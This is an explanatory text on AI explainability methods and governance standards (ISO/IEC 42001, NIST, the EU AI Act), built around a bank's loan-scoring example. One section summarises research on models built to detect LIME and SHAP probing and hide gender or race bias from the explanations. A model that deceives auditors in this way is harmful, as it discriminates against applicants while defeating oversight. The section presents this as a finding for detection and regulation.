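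Counterfactuals also depend on the bank's cut-off, unlike Shapley values for the score. If the bank raised the cut-off to 570, correcting the arrears would still be enough, but raising her income would not. Counterfactuals are therefore more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change, while an analyst studying how the model combines features may prefer Shapley values. A counterfactual can also prompt people to check their data, which could expose errors such as the mix-up of two customers with the same name.

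But the basic search does not account for how facts depend on one another. She might need a new job to earn more, which would reset her years in the job to zero and lower her score in the bank's full model. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several counterfactuals, including some that combine changes, so that people can find a realistic one.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Decisions about images are often explained with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised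 the labels of over 95% of those images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for a normally trained network as for one with random parameters or one trained on shuffled labels, it can't explain what the normal network learned.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. GradCAM passed, as did simple gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, so people who judged a map by whether it outlined the bird could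 easily have trusted a useless one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test's results depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier meant to be interpretable, still used the test to check its maps. The bank could run a similar check by getting reasons from a scrambled copy of its scorer. The reasons would be worthless if they stayed the same, but a change would not prove them correct.

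### A biased model that looks harmless

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can make an explanation fail on purpose, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had studied accidental failures. LIME and SHAP both submit altered copies of a person's data to the model, and many of these copies look unlike any real person's data. A developer can therefore build a model that recognises the copies and treats them differently. The model makes biased decisions about real applicants but harmless ones about the copies, and LIME or SHAP bases its explanation on the harmless decisions.

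Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants and of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their biased models decided on gender alone for the loans and on race alone for the defendants. The disguise worked in most cases:

| Data | Hidden feature | Cases in which LIME was fooled | Cases in which SHAP was fooled |
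|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | Gender | 91% | 85% |
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |

In these cases a harmless feature ranked first in the explanation. SHAP was harder to fool, and hiding the bias also changed some decisions. The loan model built to deceive SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased model for only 80% of test applicants.

The experiment used extreme models and assumed deliberate fraud, so it does not show how often lenders hide bias. But it gives regulators a strong reason not to accept LIME or SHAP output from a lender as proof of fairness. The disguised model still discriminated against real people, so comparing its actual decisions for men and women could reveal the bias that the explanations hid. Six years later, researchers were still working on defences against the same attack, including *SHLIME* (2025).

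### Methods that disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision, which is a problem even for honest users. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

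Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They measured whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on the German loan data, which has twenty features, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement).

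In another study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. This is worrying for the bank because an employee could run several methods and send the applicant whichever reasons looked best.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan example, LIME can give −60 for income while SHAP gives −40, and both figures follow correctly from their definitions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree on a false explanation. The bank would do better to decide what it wants to know and choose the method before it sees any results.

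### The same attribution with opposite advice

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and similar methods cannot answer some questions. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the values it gives to features add up to the difference between the output and the reference average. It is linear if, when features do not interact, each feature gets the value it would get in a model of its own.

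Suppose a model's score depends only on income, an applicant scores 500, and the average is 600. Under completeness, income's SHAP value must be −100, however the model scores slightly higher incomes. A small raise might increase her score in one model and lower it in another, where the curve dips just above her income. Both models produce the same −100, so she cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help.

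Bilodeau and colleagues treated this as a statistical test between two possibilities, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. A test's sensitivity and specificity are how reliably it recognises each possibility. They proved that for any test based only on a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing at random. The result requires a family of models flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

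The theorem concerns the worst case, so the bank might object that its own model has no strange dips. The researchers therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, picked 20 examples, and moved each numerical feature (or, for images, a sample of pixels) up and down by a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing at predicting which direction would raise the output. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did better on images. The experiments covered only neural networks, so they don't show how SHAP performs on tree-based models, a common choice for tabular data.

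Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For the applicant, this means submitting her data with a slightly higher income and reading the new score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) added that attributing an effect to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, but attributing it to a group of features can succeed. The bank might therefore report the combined effect of debts and missed payments.

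### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders, courts and hospitals should not rely on explanations of black box models. She reasoned that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model and could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones.

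Her alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard with whole-number points. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

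The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculated that if clerks mistyped 1% of the entries for those factors, more than half of all forms would contain an error.

Such models are hard to build because the algorithm must search an enormous number of possible rule lists for one that is short and accurate. CORELS minimises the share of mistakes plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin thought the extra work worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. She proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate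 interpretable methods are on the same task.

The usual reply is that some tasks need models nobody can understand. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Wachter and colleagues feared that a legal duty to explain a model's internal logic to ordinary people could rule out many standard methods. Rudin conceded that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but said she had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

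The type of data largely determines which side has the better case. For features that are meaningful by themselves, such as income and arrears, Rudin found little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. The bank should therefore at least ask for a scorecard trained on the same data before accepting a neural network. The reply to her is much stronger for raw images, sound and text, because a single pixel means little and nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Her claim that explanations must be wrong is also stronger against LIME, which imitates the model, than against a counterfactual, which can be true without describing the whole model.

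People do not necessarily make better decisions when they can see how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. The models were functionally identical but varied in their number of features and in whether participants could see their workings. Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Participants who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

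Ribeiro and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different task, in which non-experts used LIME to pick the classifier that would work better on new data. Explanations may therefore be more useful for choosing or repairing a model than for catching a single bad prediction. A loan officer has to catch bad predictions, often under time pressure and while tending to trust the machine (automation bias), so the bank should test its explanations on its own officers before relying on them.

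### NIST's four principles and the accuracy test

In September 2021 NIST published a framework that separates these issues. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
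- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

A letter in plain English that gives the wrong feature as the reason for a decision satisfies the first two principles but fails the third. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since a system can accurately explain a bad decision. The knowledge-limits principle might require the loan scorer to return no score for an applicant whose finances are unlike any in its training data. None of the methods described above does this by itself.

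A readable scorecard comes closest to meeting the accuracy principle, because the points that explain the score are the ones that produced it. The bank could still break the principle by sending applicants a misleading summary. A counterfactual is accurate in a narrower sense. The bank can confirm that the model approves the changed application, but that check does not show how the model works or whether other features mattered.

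Exact Shapley values accurately describe average contributions relative to a stated reference, but they can be false if the bank presents them as advice on what to change. LIME meets the principle only where its simple model fits well, so the bank would have to measure the fit for each applicant. Both methods can give misleading explanations if a developer designs a model to defeat them. Guided Backpropagation failed the original randomisation tests, and passing a modified version is not enough to show that its maps are accurate.

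Phillips and colleagues set no pass mark for the accuracy of explanations and allow different measures for different purposes. One test they list is to delete the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In some versions, researchers also retrain the model without those features. The bank could not do this if the software company withheld the model and its training data. A bank that wants to claim that its explanations are accurate would therefore need to agree on a test with its supplier in advance and secure the access needed to run it.

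## ISO/IEC 42001 and lack of transparency as a source of risk, from 2023

Before the bank can test its supplier's explanations, someone has to ask for the test, pay for it and decide what to do if the explanations fail. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses such decisions by setting requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives for its AI. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 and call it the first management system standard for AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, so the software company and the bank can each build a management system covering the same loan scorer.

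Other standards bodies have adopted the text unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is the Indian edition, and CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) as a European standard in March 2026. The European standard is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

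### The management cycle

The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 fit the plan-do-check-act cycle common in management standards, although the standard never uses the name. In the planning stage (clauses 4 to 7), the bank decides which AI systems to cover, identifies its stakeholders, or "interested parties", including the refused applicant, and chooses which of their requirements to address. It also adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks and trains its staff.

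Clause 8 requires the bank to carry out its plans and to repeat its assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, run internal audits and report to top management, which must review the whole system. Clause 10 requires it to act on failures. If an internal audit finds that one branch has been sending refusal letters without reasons, the bank must correct the letters, look for the cause, check whether other branches have the same fault, and later review whether its remedy worked.

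The auditor can find this fault only if the bank had already decided that its letters must contain reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set AI objectives, and to make them measurable "if practicable", but does not prescribe their content. If no law or risk assessment led the bank to require explanations, its only objective could be to process every application within a day, and it could run the whole cycle correctly without explaining any refusal.

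### From risk assessment to statement of applicability

Most of the decisions about explanations therefore depend on the risk assessment. ISO/IEC sets out the procedure in clause 6.1, which for the bank comes to seven steps:

1. Set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. Identify the risks that could help or hinder the bank's AI objectives. Estimate the consequences of each for the bank, for individuals and for societies, and its likelihood where that is possible.
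3. Compare the results with the criteria and rank the risks for treatment.
4. Choose how to treat them and determine the necessary controls. A control is any measure that keeps or changes a risk.
5. Compare these controls with the reference list in Annex A, to make sure that none is missing, and add others if the list is not enough.
6. Write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls.
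7. Draw up a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve it and accept the residual risks, which are those that remain after treatment.

The bank must design its assessment process so that repeated assessments can produce consistent, valid and comparable results. An auditor could therefore object if the bank rated the same weakness as serious in its mortgage model and trivial in its loan scorer without a reason.

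Clause 6.1.4 adds an assessment of how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The risk assessment starts from the bank's own objectives and could easily leave out a harm that does not affect the bank. When it assesses risks, the bank must therefore take into account the results of the impact assessment, which starts from the applicant. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from a British certification body, suggests topics taken from a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on impact assessment, including unintended uses, data quality, the model's development, the place and language of deployment, and failures and abuse. The bank has to document the result but may decide who else sees it, so the applicant has no right under the standard to read the assessment of a system that scored her.

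Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, which range from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. The comparison in step 5 is compulsory, but the annex states that organisations need not use every control, even though it is normative and phrases its controls with "shall". The bank must implement any control it includes in its statement of applicability.

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. It is also normative, but it uses "should", and the bank only has to consider it. The bank doesn't have to record in its statement of applicability which guidance it followed or ignored. This matters for explanations because none of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions transparency or explainability by name. Those terms appear only in the introduction, the guidance and Annex C.

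### The wording of the risk source

Annex C lists eleven objectives that an organisation might pursue and seven sources of risk that it might look for. It is informative, and organisations decide for themselves which items are relevant. Transparency and explainability together form one objective, and accountability is another. The seven risk sources are:

- a complex environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
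- the level of automation
- machine learning's dependence on data
- hardware faults
- problems in the system's life cycle, such as poor maintenance
- how mature the technology is.

The entry on accountability in Annex C describes a problem but sets no target. People used to be held accountable for their own actions, but they may now base those actions on an AI system. The bank's loan officer, who once relied on her own judgement, now refuses applicants because of a score. Annex C leaves the bank to decide whether she is still accountable for the refusal.

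Clause C.3.2 in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, which is identical to the original, describes lack of transparency as the "inability to provide appropriate information to interested parties". It adds in brackets that the risk concerns the "trustworthiness and accountability of the organization". Under this wording, the problem is a failure to inform people, regardless of the type of model used.

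A readable scorecard can therefore be a source of risk if the software company keeps its points secret and the bank can't tell applicants anything, while a neural network may not be one if the bank can give each audience the information it needs. Under this framing, managers can change the model, add an explanation method or send out documents they already have. These remedies count as equals, which Rudin would dispute.

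The answer also depends on the audience, so the bank should consider each interested party separately instead of asking only whether the system is transparent.

Three terms in C.3.2 are open to interpretation. "Inability", read literally, does not cover a bank that knows the reasons for a refusal and chooses to withhold them, although the clause's title, which refers to a "lack" of transparency, supports a broader reading. "Appropriate" is undefined, and the clause doesn't state that the information must be true, though the guidance on information for users recommends that organisations validate that it is complete, up to date and accurate. The text in brackets begins with "i.e." rather than "e.g.", which limits the risk to the organisation's own standing and leaves out the effect on an applicant who is refused a loan. Clause 6.1, however, requires the bank to consider consequences for individuals.

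A risk source is also different from a risk. A manager who knows only that a model is opaque does not know what could happen, to whom or how often. The bank has to connect the lack of information to an event, such as refusing people because of wrong records and never finding out. This is probably the framing's most useful effect, because it gives the bank's managers a concrete reason to spend money on explanations.

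The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that a lack of transparency can call for different safeguards if it raises concerns beyond those of the traditional way of doing the task. This comparison could work against applicants, because the bank could argue that its loan officers never explained their hunches very well either. That is a fair point about a single refusal, but a fault in the model affects every applicant at every branch, while a fault in one officer's judgement affects only the applicants she sees. An applicant could also at least ask the officer for her reasons.

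### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but does not give detailed guidance on how to manage risk. It refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for that guidance, which was published ten months earlier, in February 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) is the unchanged European edition of ISO/IEC 23894. Its annexes cover the same objectives and risk sources as ISO/IEC 42001 in more detail, and another annex shows by example how to match risk management to the stages of an AI system's life. The document contains only guidance and builds on ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. In places it adds nothing to ISO 31000, and for three of that standard's eight principles it states that there is no further guidance for AI.

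The document's most useful addition on transparency is its recommendation to ask stakeholders what they want from transparency and how to provide it, and then to tailor reports to different kinds of reader. Its examples are regulators, business owners and people who evaluate model risk. All three are professionals, so a bank that copied the examples would have no report for applicants. The document also warns that AI can affect more people than an organisation first foresees, which is a reason to extend the list.

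ISO/IEC 23894 also describes opacity as a danger to the organisation itself. Staff can lose skills when AI supports more of their decisions, and ready-made tools let people build systems they don't fully understand. If the bank's experienced loan officers retire and their successors have only ever read scores, the bank may have no one left who can recognise an absurd score. Intellectual property can make this worse by limiting what the bank can learn from a supplier about its own decisions.

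The document also recommends keeping an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI. A bank, for example, can't tell anyone about a second scoring tool if it doesn't know that its collections department has bought one.

### What the controls make engineers produce

The risk source leads to design work only through the controls an organisation adopts. The table below shows what staff at the bank and the software company might produce if both adopted the relevant controls and made explainability an objective.

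| Control | Product for the loan scorer |
|---|---|
| A.3 Roles and reporting of concerns | A list of the people responsible for the model, the cut-off and the correction of errors, and a channel through which staff can report problems |
| A.5 Impact assessment | An account of who could wrongly lose a loan and how, with the model's results for different groups |
| A.6.2.2 Requirements | A written requirement that the main reasons accompany every score |
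| A.6.2.3 Design documentation | A record of why the team chose its type of model and how the officer's screen presents the score |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Test methods, pass marks and results |
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Separate documents for the bank's engineers, its loan officers and the regulator |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | An automatic record of each use of the scorer |
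| A.8 Information for interested parties | Instructions for officers, a way for applicants to report harm, a plan for announcing incidents, and a list of reporting duties |
| A.9 Use | An approval procedure, an override function and checks on how officers use the score |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | A schedule that divides the duties between the two companies |

The requirement about reasons exists only if the organisation has first set an objective that calls for it. In Annex B's example, an organisation that makes fairness an objective should carry it into the requirements, the choice of data, the training and the tests. The same applies to explainability. If the software company makes explainability an objective before the design begins, its engineers have grounds to consider a scorecard or to build a function that gives reasons, whereas afterwards they can only attach an explanation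 method to the existing model.

Design documentation covers the learning method, the type of model, how outputs are presented and how people interact with the system. It would show that the team chose a neural network, but the guidance in Annex B doesn't include comparing it with an interpretable model. The bank could require that comparison itself, which is roughly what Rudin proposed in the weaker version of her argument.

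The guidance on testing contains the document's strongest provision on explanations. An organisation should define how it will evaluate whether people who make decisions from the system's outputs, or are subject to those decisions, "can adequately interpret the AI system outputs". This covers both the officer and the applicant. A tester could show them sample results and ask what the score means, what lowered it and what would change it. However, people can understand a false explanation, so the bank would also need to test whether explanations are faithful to the system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a better source for such a test.

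The control requires event logs at least while the system is in use. Annex B suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data that the system worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. Such a log would help an investigator find the wrong debts in an applicant's file. It might not show which version of the model was running or why the score was 54 unless the engineer adds fields for both, because Annex B suggests neither.

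The controls on roles have a similar gap. Annex B suggests twelve areas in which an organisation may need to assign responsibility, including security, privacy, human oversight and supplier relationships, but not explanations or complaints. A bank that assigned all twelve could still have nobody responsible for the applicant whose record shows another customer's debts. The channel for reporting concerns should have qualified staff with powers to investigate and resolve problems, and should protect people from reprisals. It is meant for employees and contractors, so an engineer could use it to report that the scorer's reasons are misleading, but the applicant has to go through A.8.

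#### Information for people outside the organisation

The stated aim of the A.8 group is to give interested parties the information they need to understand and assess risks, but its individual controls are narrower. A.8.2 requires an organisation to provide the necessary information to "users", here the loan officers. Annex B suggests twelve kinds of information, such as the system's purpose, its accuracy, how and when to override it, and whom to contact, but the reasons for an individual output are not among them.

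Under A.8.3, the bank must give interested parties, including the applicant, a way to report adverse impacts, but the control does not oblige it to reconsider her application. A.8.5 requires the bank to determine and document its obligations to report information to interested parties. If no law or contract obliged the bank to give applicants reasons, it could satisfy the control by documenting that it had no such obligation. The taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 can help the bank decide what to disclose, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require anyone to use it.

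#### Use and suppliers

The controls on use are more practical. The guidance to A.9.3 lists accountability, transparency and explainability as separate objectives for responsible use, and suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the system's decisions. Reviewers need both a technical means of overriding the system and management's permission to use it. The guidance also includes considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all.

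A.10 covers the division of responsibilities between the two companies. Under Annex B, an organisation should document every party involved in the system's life cycle and determine each party's responsibilities. The buyer should also obtain adequate documentation and require corrective action if the supplier's system doesn't perform as intended. A supplier should tell its customers the limits within which its system is valid. For example, if the software company trained the scorer only on salaried employees, it should tell the bank so that officers can treat scores for the self-employed with caution.

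Without A.10, both management systems could work well and still leave the applicant without an explanation, because neither company had built the reasons function. The software company could reasonably decide that explaining refusals is the bank's job, since the bank makes the decisions. The bank could reasonably leave out the development controls, since it doesn't build models and ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation's role to affect which controls apply.

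### A risk-register entry for the loan scorer

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks and how it treats them. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a format for one. The following example entry and all its figures are invented.

Suppose that 40 refusals a year rest on a wrong record, such as another customer's debts. Because the scorer returns only a number, nobody knows which facts to check. Five of the errors come to light by chance, so 35 applicants a year never get a correction. The bank rates likelihood by the number of such cases a year:

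- 1: none
- 2: 1 to 10
- 3: 11 to 30
- 4: 31 to 100
- 5: more than 100.

It also rates consequences from 1 to 5, multiplies the two ratings, and accepts any risk that scores 8 or less.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk source | The bank can't give officers or applicants the reasons for a score |
| Event | A wrong record leads to a refusal, and nobody finds the error |
| Consequences | An applicant loses a loan she could have repaid; the bank loses a customer and may face action by the regulator |
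| Before treatment | Likelihood 4 × consequence 4 = 16, unacceptable |
| Treatment | Obtain reasons from the supplier, send them to applicants, and correct errors they report |
| Controls from Annex A | A.3.2 (a named person corrects errors), A.6.2.4 (tests of understanding), A.6.2.8 (logs), A.8.2 (instructions for officers), A.8.3 (reports from applicants), A.10.2 and A.10.3 (supplier's duties) |
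| The bank's own controls | Reasons in every refusal letter; a test of whether the reasons are faithful; an appeal that can reverse the refusal |
| Evidence | The contract, test results, sample letters, logs, appeal records, and the job description that gives the named person power to reverse decisions |
| After treatment | Likelihood 2 × consequence 4 = 8, acceptable |
| Residual risk | About ten uncorrected refusals a year; the head of credit accepts this and reviews it after twelve months or at the next change of model |

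The bank expects the reasons to help applicants and officers find 30 of the 40 errors, leaving ten. The consequence rating stays at 4, because a wrongful refusal does as much harm to each remaining applicant as before. The scores make it look as if the risk had halved, although the number of uncorrected refusals fell by about 70%. These ratings help a manager rank risks, but they are not measurements, and the bank should keep the underlying case numbers next to them.

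Most of the improvement comes from the three controls that the bank added itself: a letter with reasons, a faithfulness test and an appeal. Annex A contains no equivalent to any of them. ISO/IEC 42001 allows such additions and requires them where the bank's chosen risk treatment needs them, so a careful organisation can still do well, but a less careful one could work through all of Annex A without thinking of any of the three.

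The accuracy of the entry also depends on the faithfulness test. If the explanation method named the wrong reason for ten of the 30 applicants who should have spotted an error, those ten would read that their short time in the job counted most against them, see nothing wrong with that, and give up. Twenty refusals a year would then go uncorrected, raising the likelihood to 3 and the score to 12, which is above the bank's limit. Without the test, the register would still show 8.

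The bank could also treat the risk by replacing the neural network with a scorecard. It then wouldn't need to test a separate explanation method, but it would still need letters and appeals, because some of the records fed to the model would still be wrong. A fair assessment would compare the cost of a new model with the cost of testing explanations for as long as the old one stays in use.

The head of credit formally accepts a residual risk that falls on the ten applicants, who don't know about it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires approval from designated management but not agreement from the people affected.

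### No minimum level of explainability

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum level of explainability, and the bank chooses its own limit for acceptable risk. A competitor with the same scorer and the same 35 cases a year could set its limit at 16, accept the risk untreated and send letters without reasons. It could still conform to the standard if it had documented its assessment properly and no law or contract required it to do more.

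An organisation can also leave out Annex A controls, for example because the risk assessment didn't find them necessary or because no external requirement calls for them. This makes the early ratings decisive. If the competitor rated the consequence of a wrongful refusal at 2, the score would be 8, and each later step would follow logically from that number. The competitor might not even have to give a reason for leaving out explanations, because Annex A contains no control that covers them.

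Under the guidance, the competitor would have a less visible option, which is to adopt A.6.2.4 but test only the scorer's accuracy, not whether people can interpret its outputs. Its statement of applicability would still list the control as included. The one passage in the guidance on controls that mentions explaining an output, in B.7.2, applies only "if the system requires transparency and explainability", and it does not specify who decides whether a system does.

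An auditor would have some grounds to object. The competitor must assess consequences for individuals, and a rating of 2 looks hard to defend if its own impact assessment describes people losing homes or businesses. Its policy must contain a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones. It must also show that it considered the guidance in Annex B. But the auditor would have no threshold to point to, and would have to argue that the competitor's judgement was unreasonable.

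The case for this design is that no single threshold would suit every sector. Annex D lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy among the sectors where organisations may use the standard. A rule strict enough to be useful to a loan applicant would be excessive for software that predicts when a pump needs oil. There is also no accepted unit for expressing a minimum, since researchers' explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. A fixed level might also encourage organisations to do no more than it requires. On this view, organisations follow the procedure in ISO/IEC 42001 and take their thresholds from laws, contracts and sector standards. Annex D supports this reading by recommending that organisations combine the standard with others, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices.

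This argument is convincing against a universal number, but less so as a reason to let organisations keep their own numbers vague or private. The standard could have required every organisation whose AI makes or supports decisions about people to state what explanation each audience receives, how it tested that explanation and what result it considered good enough. The bank and the pump maker would give very different answers, and both could conform. IEEE 7001 already works roughly this way. It leaves the choice of level open but calls for a separate result for each audience.

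ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". Someone who wants to know how seriously a lender takes explanations may therefore need to ask for its statement of applicability and its risk criteria. In sample wording from ISOQAR, the scope of a certificate refers to a numbered revision of the statement, so a buyer can ask for the right one. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certification bodies, but it does not add a minimum level of explainability to ISO/IEC 42001.

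### Comparison with the NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eleven months before ISO/IEC 42001. NIST issues no certificates for the framework, which describes 72 outcomes under four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context and possible impacts), Measure (tests and monitoring) and Manage (the response to risks). The framework is more explicit than ISO/IEC 42001 about explanations. One outcome is that the organisation has explained, validated and documented its model, and another is that people can appeal against a system's results.

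NIST also published a crosswalk, a table that matches each of the 72 outcomes with parts of ISO/IEC 42001. It used the final draft, so users should check the references against the published edition. It also contains a few slips, such as a repeated row and a clause number with the wrong title. Four of its rows bear directly on transparency and accountability:

| Outcome in the NIST framework | Main matches in ISO/IEC 42001 | Difference |
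|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.8: examine and document risks to do with transparency and accountability | Risk assessment, impact assessment, objectives for development and use | Close match, but ISO/IEC 42001 names these risks only in guidance and an informative annex |
| Measure 2.9: explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context | Data provenance, deployment, technical documentation, information for users | None of the matching passages asks for an explanation of the model's outputs |
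| Measure 3.3: let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes | Information for users, external reporting, communication of incidents | Reporting is covered, appeals are not |
| Manage 1.4: document the remaining risks to buyers and end users | Impact assessment, technical documentation, information for users | ISO/IEC 42001 also requires managers to accept residual risks |

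The matches for Measure 2.9 do not show that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system has explained its models. The company could follow all four matching passages by recording where its data came from, planning the launch, and writing a technical file and a user manual. The crosswalk also leaves out the passage on testing whether people can interpret outputs, which is arguably the closest match in the document. It works well for finding a subject from one text in the other, but it is poor evidence that an organisation has achieved the outcomes in the left-hand column.

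Most of the matches on these subjects also refer to Annex B, whose guidance an organisation may depart from without recording this in its statement of applicability. The NIST framework is no stricter, because all its outcomes are voluntary, and it doesn't specify how good an explanation must be either. ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger on procedure. A bank that conforms to it has to carry out its assessments, keep the records, audit itself and get a manager's approval for the risks it leaves in place. The NIST framework recommends many of the same steps but doesn't require them.

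The NIST outcome Measure 1.1, under which organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, would be particularly useful to the bank. If the software company refuses the access needed to test whether the software's reasons are faithful, the bank would have to record the risk as unmeasured instead of guessing a likelihood of 2.

The bank can use the two documents together in one management system. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 allows organisations to take additional controls from existing sources. The bank could copy the outcomes on explanation, appeals and unmeasured risks into its statement of applicability as its own controls. Its internal auditors would then have to check them as part of the management system, and could record a nonconformity if the bank stopped hearing appeals.

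## The EU AI Act and the standards written for it, from 2024

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the bank choose how much explanation is enough. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets duties that the bank and the software company can't reduce by rewriting their risk criteria. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and border control. The law firm COBALT names creditworthiness assessment among the listed uses, so the loan scorer is high-risk. The software company is its provider and the bank is its deployer.

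### Transparency by design under Article 13

Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The duty benefits the loan officer directly, and the applicant only through her. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. According to VDE, they have to suit the competence and needs of the people who deploy the system. The Act specifies the contents:

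| Required content | What the software company might write for the loan scorer |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | Its name, its address and a contact for reporting faults |
| Intended purpose | Scoring individuals' applications for personal loans |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything that could affect them | The error rate, and a warning that it rises for people with irregular incomes |
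| Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | A warning against using the score to screen tenants or job applicants |
| The system's ability to supply information that explains its output, where applicable | How to call up the main reasons for a score |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Error rates by age group and for the self-employed |
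| Specifications for the input data, when appropriate | How recent the debt records must be |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | What a score of 54 implies about the chance of repayment |
| Changes planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | Yearly retraining on new loans |
| Human oversight measures | When and how an officer may override the score |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | The server requirements and the schedule of updates |
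| Ways to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | Where the log files are and what each field means |

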